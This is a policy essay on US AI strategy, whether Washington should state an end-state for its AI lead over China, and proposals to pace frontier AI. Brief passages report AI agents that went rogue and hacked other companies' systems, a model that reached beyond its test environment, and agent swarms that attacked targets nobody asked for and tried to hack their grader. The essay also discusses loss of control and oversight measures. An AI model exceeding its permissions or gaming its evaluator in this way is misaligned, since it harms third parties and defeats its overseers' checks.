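| 10 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 13 | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| 16 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The rival reaches every level exactly six months after the United States. Measured in years of ordinary research, though, the gap grows to five years before closing again. A lead that large might be enough to break into an opponent's networks at will or make its weapons useless.

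A lead could therefore be decisive for a while without being permanent. It would become permanent if AI capabilities had no ceiling within reach and research kept getting faster, so that a six-month lead gave a larger and larger advantage. Otherwise, to make the lead permanent, the United States would have to use its advantage to stop the rival's programme while the gap was wide. In the example, officials in Washington would have about a year to decide whether to do that.

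Researchers disagree about how close such powerful AI is. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its timelines in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All the contributors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one leading laboratory. If they are right, the Trump administration, whose term ends in January 2029, would decide how to use or end an American lead.

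Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan set out a different view on the same day, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They also expect AI to improve quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they do not assume that this will lead to superintelligence, and they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks.

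The disagreement matters because a lead in the laboratory is only useful once somebody applies it. If Kapoor and his colleagues are right, the gap in the example might close before the armed forces had made much use of it. The Pentagon's record of adopting AI years after American companies supports their view. Cyberattacks may be an exception, because using a model that can break into a network requires no new factory or training course.

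### What the four main documents contain

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a person. Superintelligence usually means AI far better than the best people in nearly every field. Researchers worry about loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it.

None of these terms appears in NSM-25, although Biden expected rapid progress. He wrote that the forces behind recent advances showed "little sign of abating" and that AI might continue to become "more powerful and general-purpose". He also came close to the subject of AI-driven research when he told the AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models by April 2025. The tests were to cover whether a model could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" and whether it could "automate development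 and deployment of other models with such capabilities".

That amounts to a test for AI that builds other AI, at least the dangerous kind. But it would probably have given little warning of the acceleration in the example, because the Institute was to test models before their public release, and a company can use a new model for its own research long before releasing it. The Institute was to send its findings to the developer and the president's national security adviser, but Biden assigned nobody to work out what a positive result would mean for the competition with other countries.

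NSM-25 refers to loss of control only indirectly, by adopting the definitions in Biden's 2023 executive order. That order lists permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception as one possible mark of a dangerous "dual-use foundation model". Biden told the Institute to issue guidance on testing such models, and listed weapons, cyberattacks, harassment, misuse and general risk management as topics.

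The Bureau of Industry and Security planned the diffusion rule, with its twelve-month lag for national operators, around fast but fairly steady AI progress. If research sped up tenfold, that lag would equal ten years of research at the ordinary pace.

The rule's control on model weights would have weakened as training became more efficient. If AI researchers made training ten times as efficient, a developer could match a model at the 10^26 threshold with only 10^25 operations and send the weights abroad without a licence. Commerce would have had to keep lowering the threshold to control models with the same abilities. A sudden acceleration would therefore have made the rule's planned lead much larger while greatly weakening its protection against theft and copying.

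In the quotation that opens the White House's Action Plan, Trump says that breakthroughs could "reshape the global balance of power". The Action Plan says that even experts often cannot explain why a frontier model produced a particular answer. It recommends that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a programme on understanding AI systems, controlling them and making them harder to fool, because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence or wherever lives are at stake. Such research could also help prevent a loss of control.

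NSPM-11, published as the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), does not mention AGI, superintelligence, loss of control or AI that does AI research. Its closest reference to future AI is a plan for secure computing facilities to run "next-generation AI systems". It does require AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". Trump also ordered agencies to prioritize research on making AI reliable and controllable.

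Those provisions would help if a model behaved unexpectedly. But the detailed rule on control guards against interference by suppliers and adversaries. The memorandum's definition of an AI incident covers poor performance, lost or leaked data, malfunctions and attacks, but it does not clearly cover a system that works perfectly while pursuing the wrong goal.

Trump's instructions on speed may also miss the most important models. He told agencies to close the capability gap between their own AI and the AI available to the public. In the example, the fastest-growing gap is inside the leading companies, between the models they sell and the ones they keep for research. His 90-day and 120-day deadlines are short for a federal agency, but if AI advanced ten times as fast as usual, 120 days would bring more than three years of ordinary progress.

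The public text of NSPM-11 promises a "decisive" advantage but doesn't discuss the technology most likely to produce one. None of its tasks is to prepare for the moment when the advantage becomes decisive, though the classified annex may cover more.

### A Manhattan Project and a committee

Advisers to Congress have been more direct. The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission is a bipartisan panel that Congress created in 2000 to study the security effects of economic ties with China. In its 2024 annual report, published less than four weeks after NSM-25, the commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" devoted to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.

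The commissioners defined AGI as AI that would match or exceed human abilities in every area of thought and surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. To achieve it, they wanted Congress to let the government sign large multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies its highest priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

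Unlike most official aims in AI, acquiring AGI could be completed, if officials agreed on a test for it. The recommendation includes no proposal for what the United States should do after that. The original Manhattan Project had a similar gap until May 1945, two months before the first test, when Secretary of War Henry Stimson set up a committee to advise on using the bomb and on controlling atomic energy after the war. The United States was then the only nuclear power for four years, until the Soviet test of 1949. If the AI Futures Project is right about the pace of AI progress, a government with AGI might have far less time to decide what to do.

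A year later, Trump made the same comparison for a different programme. An executive order from the White House (2025) launched the Genesis Mission, which it called "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Mission is to train AI models on the government's huge collection of scientific data and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. NSPM-11 later directed the Energy Department to use the Mission for national security as well. The government is therefore deliberately trying to automate science, but it describes the benefits as discoveries and does not describe a contest for AGI.

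Congress took a more cautious step in the defence authorisation act for 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025. It told the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, led jointly by the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must develop policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including systems that "approach or achieve" AGI. It must also forecast the technology's path, assess adversaries' progress, and work out how humans would keep control of such systems.

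This is the most explicit official assignment on AGI in any of the texts discussed here, and unlike the commission's proposal, it is law. The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027. Its duties suit a military department that may have to use AGI or face an enemy that has it. A president would have to answer the larger question of whether the United States should share such a system, use it to stop others or bargain with it.

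NSPM-11 does not mention the committee, although Trump signed the memorandum two months after the deadline for setting the committee up. The act also closes the committee on 31 December 2027, about when the country would need it most if the AI Futures Project's forecast is right.

### Everything becomes "super intelligence"

In late September 2026, the term "superintelligence" suddenly became common in official documents because Trump had made it a new name for AI. He had proposed the name to the United Nations General Assembly, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he then asked his social media followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and that about 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to the first.

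On 29 September he signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". It tells agencies to use "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in new letters, reports, websites and policy documents. Existing laws, rules and contracts keep the old words. The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that the legal meaning has not changed. Super intelligence includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, such as a program that suggests films.

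The order requires agencies to use certain terms but adds nothing new about how capable American AI should become. It also makes planning slightly harder, because officials can no longer use "super intelligence" to mean only AI far beyond human ability. A budget line for "super intelligence" could now also fund simpler tools, such as a chatbot that answers questions about tax forms.

The order did leave room to fix this by giving Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition to Congress. He could have used the definition to separate ordinary AI from much more powerful systems. Wiley's lawyers expected him to build instead on a speech he had given at the United Nations that month, in which he stressed economic growth and scientific discovery and opposed new international bodies that could constrain innovation.

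### The White House Accord

Trump also signed an agreement that day with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies were under pressure to make commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had gone rogue and hacked into other companies' systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Meta had disclosed an incident in which a model reached beyond its test environment. A week earlier, a Reuters/Ipsos poll had found that 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

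The White House Accord on Super Intelligence fits on one page, with a second for signatures. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes it at length. Each company that trains or deploys frontier models is to have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and use
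- an internal team that checks that those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them independently
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards as models improve, and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

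The Accord goes further than NSM-25 in one way, because the companies agreed to monitor their models during training, while Biden's tests came before a model's public release. Monitoring during training could catch a model that a company was using only for its own research, which is where an acceleration would probably start.

But the company would find out first. The four layers end at the board of directors, so a company that discovered its AI had begun to speed up research tenfold could meet every requirement without telling the government. A president who wanted time to decide how to use a decisive lead would depend on the company to volunteer the information. It might well do so, since most of the six companies already work closely with Washington.

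The Accord creates no new legal requirements, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding", compared it to a constitution, and said that AI companies should police themselves. He also told reporters that he was considering a ten-person board to oversee the safety of AI tools. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were accepting responsibility.

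The Accord deals with the safety of each company's products, and none of its four layers covers what the United States would do with an advantage over China. Companies have been blunter with their investors. Basu notes that Anthropic's share prospectus, leaked the same week, warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days later Trump announced a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In a post quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), he said it would coordinate federal efforts "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and that it would protect the interests and improve the lives of all Americans.

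Only one of the autumn initiatives, the Super Intelligence Force, directly concerns a lead, and its aim is open-ended. In the new vocabulary, leading in super intelligence means leading in AI of every kind, so the name does not show that Trump expects machines to surpass people soon.

The membership suggests a broad remit. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They are to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, and they report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

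If AI research began to accelerate, a small group with direct access to the president could be useful. Clayton already has access to intelligence on foreign AI, so he would be well placed to judge how far behind rivals were. But his assignment is about keeping a lead, so he would have to add the question of what to do with a decisive one.

### Could the United States spend part of its lead?

Some company leaders want to use a lead to gain time for safety. In his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei argued that a country with a clear lead could use some of it to learn how AI systems work before building much more powerful ones. In November 2026, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed that Congress require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

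The earlier example shows how much such a wait would reduce the lead. Suppose the United States pauses for two months at the point where its AI could take over the research. It then has four months at ten times the ordinary speed before the rival reaches that point, by which time it is 40 months ahead instead of 60. A three-month pause would leave it 30 months ahead. Both leads are much larger than the original six months, and only a six-month pause would eliminate the lead.

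The calculation depends on knowing the size of the lead. If officials believed a rival was six months behind when it was only two months behind, a three-month pause would put the rival ahead. A rival could also close the gap by stealing the American model during the pause. A government that wanted to use part of its lead for a pause would therefore need good intelligence and strong security, and both NSM-25 and NSPM-11 order improvements in those areas.

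The official documents describe a more limited use of a lead for safety. NSM-25 and the Action Plan include early testing, and the diffusion rule includes staged releases. Under both measures, other countries wait while American developers continue at full speed. This can help a government prepare for a rival's next model, but it gives nobody extra time to understand the most advanced model.

Neither memorandum provides for an American pause. Biden wanted the government to move with "responsible speed", which allows for some care, but he also feared losing ground to competitors. Trump told agencies to obtain the best models "without delay". Aiming for the largest possible lead makes a pause hard to justify, since every month spent on safety shrinks the lead.

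The public may be more willing, since 55% of respondents in the September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll said slowing AI development would be good. Of the texts signed that month, the Accord is the easiest place to add a waiting period, because the companies could do so when they meet to update their standards. The chief executive who proposed a waiting period signed the Accord.

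## Is it a mistake to leave the end-state unstated?

A waiting period for AI developers would be easier to defend if the government had said what it wants its lead for, but the AI documents mostly leave that unstated. Specialists on China have argued for years about whether Washington should describe how its wider rivalry with Beijing ends, and most of their arguments apply to AI too. *Defining Success*, which Blanchette and McElwee compiled for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in October 2024, includes contributions from more than 20 of these specialists. Some people in the debate want the United States to win the competition, while others want it to manage the competition and avoid a war.

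### A rivalry with no final victory

The best-known argument against promising an ending comes from Sullivan and Campbell (2019), who went on to run American policy. In *Competition Without Catastrophe*, they wanted a strategy that would last whatever happened to the Chinese system. Engelsberg Ideas' *Imagining the endgame of the US-China rivalry* quotes the main passage, in which they sought "a steady state of clear-eyed coexistence" on terms that favoured American interests and values. They did not expect a definitive ending like that of the Cold War. They argued that coexistence required the United States to treat competition as "a condition to be managed" and stop looking for a solution to it.

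According to Kritik Bakis' *In Search of a China Strategy*, the Biden administration maintained that the competition "is simply not going to resolve in a neat and decisive end state". On this view, asking when the AI competition will end makes as little sense as asking when Toyota will finish competing with Ford.

But the 2019 essay gives little support for leaving the end-state unstated. In its opening paragraphs, Sullivan and Campbell complained that people who spoke of "strategic competition" had not worked out what the competition was over or what it meant to win. They warned that without clear ends, policy would drift towards "competition for competition's sake". Their steady state is also an end-state in the sense used here, because it is a lasting condition that a government can describe in advance.

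John Lee and Lavina Lee, writing for the Hudson Institute, took a similar position. They expected a constant struggle with a China that would keep its ambitions and much of its strength, but they still defined success for the United States and Australia as a lasting and favourable state of affairs in which China did not dominate East Asia.

To apply this idea to AI, officials would have to say how close China could come to American capability, which uses both countries would give up, and what would happen if China caught up. Sullivan's 2022 call for the largest possible lead is hard to reconcile with a steady state, because it would have the United States constantly trying to widen the gap.

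### Would a stated goal tie the government's hands?

Announcing a goal makes it harder for a government to settle for less. In January 1943 President Franklin Roosevelt declared that the Allies would accept only unconditional surrender. Critics have argued ever since that this gave the Germans and Japanese a reason to fight on, and in August 1945 the Americans let Japan keep its emperor after all. If the announced goal is modest, a rival may treat it as an opening bid. For example, if Washington announced that it could accept a six-month lead over China, Chinese negotiators would probably ask for a three-month gap instead.

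A Reagan Foundation essay on the end-state question warns that a goal such as a "1991-style" outcome, meaning a collapse like the Soviet one, sets a very high bar and may impede American purposes. It proposes aiming instead for a condition that the United States can achieve at reasonable cost and risk, on a timetable it can plan for, and with lasting support from Americans and their allies.

The worry that stating an end-state would limit the government's options also applies to the goals it has already announced. A president who has promised "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance will have to explain any agreement that leaves China with a strong AI industry, because a limited settlement will look like a retreat from that promise. So the current documents don't preserve much freedom to bargain.

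### Too early, or in the wrong place?

Officials can also reasonably say that nobody knows enough about AI to describe where the competition should end. Amodei's change of mind shows how quickly a fixed plan could have gone out of date. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that slowing AI down had made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By September 2026, he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

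This is a good reason not to write a particular model or number of chips into an end-state, but a weaker reason not to describe relations between countries. For example, the United States could say that it wants neither side to be able to disable the other's nuclear forces with AI. That condition would mean the same thing however capable the best models of 2030 turned out to be. Reagan's 1983 directive on the Soviet Union likewise described a political system without having to forecast anyone's weapons.

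Another defence of leaving the end-state unstated is that export rules and software procurement plans are the wrong place for grand strategy. That is true, since the Commerce Department has no authority to decide how the United States and China will live together, and a licensing officer needs a threshold more than a statement of long-term goals. But the documents that do set grand strategy don't settle the matter either. The 2025 national security strategy and the 2026 defence strategy describe an acceptable relationship with China but contain little about AI, so no public document connects the two subjects.

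### How would anyone recognise success?

Matt Pottinger and Mike Gallagher made the main case for naming a goal in *Foreign Affairs* in April 2024. Gallagher, a Republican congressman, had chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). The committee posted the essay's opening as *No Substitute for Victory* (2024). Pottinger and Gallagher credited Biden with strengthening alliances and restricting technology, but accused him of putting "processes over outcomes". They wanted the United States to win the competition, and defined winning as China's rulers giving up trying to prevail over the United States and its friends, and the Chinese people exploring forms of government that did not rely on repression.

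Gallagher had complained earlier, in an essay on the Hudson Institute's website, that the new cold war had begun "without an end in mind". He wrote that Americans argued bitterly during the first cold war, but mostly about how to contain the Soviet Union and seldom about whether to do so. World Politics Review argued that Washington can never know whether it has won unless it knows its ultimate goal.

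Controls on AI chips reduce American companies' sales and strain relations with allies. A government might accept those harms for a time to reach a particular position, but without such a position in mind, it can't tell when another year of controls is no longer worthwhile.

*Foreign Affairs* published three replies, which ChinaTalk's *What’s the Endgame for US-China?* quotes at length. Rush Doshi, who had just left Biden's National Security Council, thought that a policy of seeking the end of Communist rule would make the rivalry a matter of survival for China's leaders, who would then have little reason to hold back. He doubted that China would collapse, since it was the first American competitor in a century whose economy was more than 60% the size of America's. He added that a collapse might not help, because communist rule in Russia had eventually given way to Vladimir Putin's.

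Jessica Chen Weiss, a Cornell professor, and James Steinberg, a former deputy secretary of state, expected open confrontation to strengthen nationalism in China and drive away American partners. Paul Heer, once the intelligence agencies' top analyst on East Asia, thought Matt Pottinger and Mike Gallagher had misjudged China's aims. He believed Beijing was competing ruthlessly for power and wealth but was not trying to impose its system on the world.

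Replying in *What Does America Want from China?*, Pottinger and Gallagher denied that pressure would make Beijing more aggressive. They cited Richard Pipes, the historian who drafted Reagan's 1983 directive, to argue that communist dictatorships become more aggressive as they grow more comfortable. They also disputed Doshi's comparison of economies, citing a 1970s CIA estimate that put the Soviet economy at 57% of the American one, not far below China's 65%.

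None of this supports leaving the end-state unstated. Doshi objected to one particular goal and wanted Washington to state a more limited one, making clear that its aims were "not limitless but tied to specific interests". The replies do show that stating a bad end-state can be worse than stating none, because a rival that expects to be destroyed has less to lose from a war.

The debate also raises a problem particular to AI. Suppose China became a democracy, gave up its claims on its neighbours and then built the best AI in the world. Pottinger and Gallagher would have their victory, but the AI Action Plan's aim of unchallenged dominance would have failed. Officials who want both would need to decide which matters more, and whether they object to China's government or to any country being ahead.

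In *Competition with China*, Alex Wong, who later served for a few months in 2025 as Trump's deputy national security adviser, called "what are we competing for?" the central question of strategy. Zack Cooper and Hal Brands found that American leaders had not agreed on an answer, and wrote that Washington had accepted competition "without identifying a theory of victory".

### What a rival does when it expects permanent defeat

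A stated end-state might also change how the rival behaves. Shirk (2024), in *Concrete Goals and Strategic Bargaining with China*, argued that the United States should set concrete goals to give Beijing an incentive to act more responsibly. She assumed that Americans would have to coexist with the Communist Party for the foreseeable future.

Some theoretical work on AI supports her. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that can go faster by taking less care. In their model, the more each team minds another team winning, the less care the teams take.

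A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows why. Suppose a country can develop a very powerful AI system carefully or in a hurry. If it is careful, it has a 40% chance of finishing first, and its system is safe. If it hurries, it has a 70% chance of finishing first, but a winning system then has a 20% chance of causing a disaster for everyone. Finishing first safely is worth 100 and a disaster is worth 0. Finishing second is worth *L*, and for simplicity the rival's system is always safe. The expected values are

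careful: 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × *L* = 40 + 0.6*L*

hurried: 0.7 × 0.8 × 100 + 0.3 × *L* = 56 + 0.3*L*

Hurrying is the better choice when *L* is below about 53.

| What second place is worth | Value of being careful | Value of hurrying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75, a secure and prosperous second place | 85 | 78.5 | Careful |
| 50 | 70 | 71 | Hurry, narrowly |
| 0, as bad as a disaster | 40 | 56 | Hurry |

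The rows differ only in what happens to the loser, not in the technology. If the United States tells China that second place means permanent subordination, it lowers *L* and gives China a reason to hurry, which raises the risk for Americans as well.

The first of two serious objections is that China may not believe an American promise about what second place would mean for it. The United States could break its word once it had a decisive lead, and China could do little about it. A written end-state would therefore need backing that China could check or keep, such as inspections or chips already in Chinese data centres.

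The other objection, from Pottinger and Gallagher, is that if ambition drives Beijing more than fear does, a comfortable second place will not satisfy it, and China will use the respite to catch up. They pointed out that Doshi's own book had found that Chinese leaders felt threatened even while American policy was largely welcoming. Both motives probably matter, and nobody outside Beijing can measure them well. But if Washington made an offer that depended on Chinese conduct, it would lose little if Beijing turned it down, and it would learn something from the refusal.

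### Does talk of a race create one?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two researchers at Cambridge University, warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could do harm even if no race was under way, by making governments too anxious to deliberate or cooperate. If a real race followed, they expected developers to neglect safety, and they worried about how much power the winner would hold.

Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in 2025 in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a paper on the supposed US-China race to superintelligence. He found little evidence that the Chinese government was then pursuing a crash programme to get there first. He warned that Americans who believed it was could resist regulation and act in ways that gave China good reason to start racing.

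The atomic bomb is a similar case. Physicists pressed for an American bomb largely because they feared a German one. The German army had given up in 1942 on building a weapon, and Allied investigators learned in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near having one. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the project because its purpose had gone, but almost everyone else kept working on it.

In a 2021 article, *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Paul Scharre thought that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race as scholars use the term, but he feared that armed forces which believed they were in a race would cut corners on testing. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities a lead refers to, how large it must be and how long it must last. He also asks why anyone should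 assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make every other kind of national strength irrelevant.

Defenders of the race framing think it describes a real contest. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump's instincts on the subject. China's 2017 plan to lead in AI by 2030 is good evidence of competition but weaker evidence of a race to one decisive invention, since a country can lead in using AI in factories and hospitals without building a superintelligence.

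Talk of a race can also help a democracy act. ChinaTalk's author doubted that Congress would pay for research or reform immigration and defence unless politicians presented China as the main enemy. He recalled that many young Americans went into government service after listening to President John F. Kennedy. But he also noted that Kennedy's rhetoric and aggressive posture helped push the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev towards putting missiles in Cuba.

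Kennedy's race to the Moon also had a clear finish, so a government can get the benefits of race language and still say where the race ends.

### What allies are joining, and who decides in a hurry

An ally that adopts American export controls gives up sales to China, perhaps for decades. Its government would want to know whether the controls are meant to press China for a settlement or to divide the world permanently. Doshi argued that managing the rivalry responsibly lets allies "confidently buy into Washington's strategy". The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Charting the End State for US Strategy Toward China* (2025) favours containing China and isolating it diplomatically, but even it warns that many countries that want American partnership will turn to Beijing if the United States antagonises them.

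Vagueness about the end-state has advantages, though. Japan, India and Qatar want different things from the United States and China, so they might not agree on a text about China's future, but they can all sign one about secure supply chains. Pax Silica's founding declaration named no adversary, which probably helped it attract members. But this works only while membership requires little of members. Allies who are expected to make larger sacrifices will ask harder questions about what those sacrifices are for.

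The risk of deciding in haste is more specific to AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He notes that four years earlier AI models could hardly program, and now they do most of the programming at the leading AI developers. If a lead became decisive within months, a president without a plan would have to improvise one with whichever advisers were available.

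A secret plan would solve this problem without alarming Beijing, but it would not reassure allies or influence rivals.

### Three end-states from outside the government

*Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's October 2024 essay on the benefits of AI, describes an end-state. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one, by scaling up quickly, securing its supply chain and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the contest in return for the benefits. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand. This is a fairly clear answer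 to when the competition ends, but it requires China's rulers to accept a lasting defeat.

In *Situational Awareness*, a long essay from June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed that the United States offer China a deal once China could see that the United States was going to win decisively. He expected the American government to take charge of the effort to build superintelligence and thought it would need a healthy lead so that it could slow down for safety at the critical moment. Under the deal, Washington would promise not to interfere in China's internal affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, while China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. Aschenbrenner wanted the offer partly to prevent a desperate Chinese attack, but the timing makes that harder, because China sees only a rival racing for decisive power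 until the offer arrives and has no way to enforce the deal afterwards.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rejected the idea of a decisive lead in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that rivals would sabotage any attempt at sole dominance, starting with spying and cyberattacks on training runs and escalating as far as bombing data centres. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They wanted governments to stabilise it, for example by agreeing which actions would bring which responses and by building data centres far from cities. The great powers would also cooperate to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, while each strengthened its own economy and chip industry. This end-state requires neither trust nor surrender, but it would last only while sabotage still worked, and each side would need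 to see how far the other had advanced. Monitoring would be difficult if progress came from better algorithms that fit on a laptop.

### The 2026 proposals to pace AI

By 2026 the argument had shifted to controlling the speed of the contest. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei took up the phrase in September.

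He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the system that graded their work. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

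Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. AI companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

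Amodei (2026) followed on 30 November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI improving itself without human involvement), and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still opposed a pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

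Pacing is a way of competing more safely, and Amodei expected it to leave the American lead intact. He wanted the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry criticised the September essay, which had also asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips to China and to block remote access to them. China had a clear reason to object, since it would accept limits on its AI in return for safety but would stay behind.

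Amodei drew criticism at home, though Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably in September. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes their support but objects to letting the industry police itself, particularly on the advice of a company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Leavy thought a slowdown would benefit China. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a chilly reception outside Anthropic for the November proposals.

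### How much have officials adopted?

Government texts contain several elements of these proposals, but mostly the ones that build or protect a lead.

| Element | Who proposed it | Closest official counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| A coalition that shares AI technology | Amodei | The Action Plan's alliance and Pax Silica, for partners |
| Keeping advanced chips from China | Amodei | The export controls since 2022, although Trump has allowed some sales |
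| A government effort to build superintelligence | Aschenbrenner | A commission's 2024 advice to Congress to fund a programme to acquire AGI |
| Shared benefits for a rival that stops competing | Amodei and Aschenbrenner | None |
| Stability through mutual vulnerability | Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | The phrase "strategic stability" at the 2026 summits, alongside a promise of "decisive" advantage in NSPM-11 |
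| Cooperation with China against misuse by terrorists | Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | The American aim for the AI dialogue with China |
| Outside evaluators in AI companies | Amodei | The voluntary White House Accord |
| A limit on the speed of frontier development | Amodei | None |

The resemblance does not show that officials took these ideas from the essays. The chip controls began two years before any of the three proposals appeared.

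The rows on evaluators and speed could change first. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give the Accord legal force. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, have joined calls for AI legislation, though the White House may resist. An offer to China would depend much more on the president, who conducts the negotiations and whose Commerce Department issues the chip licences.
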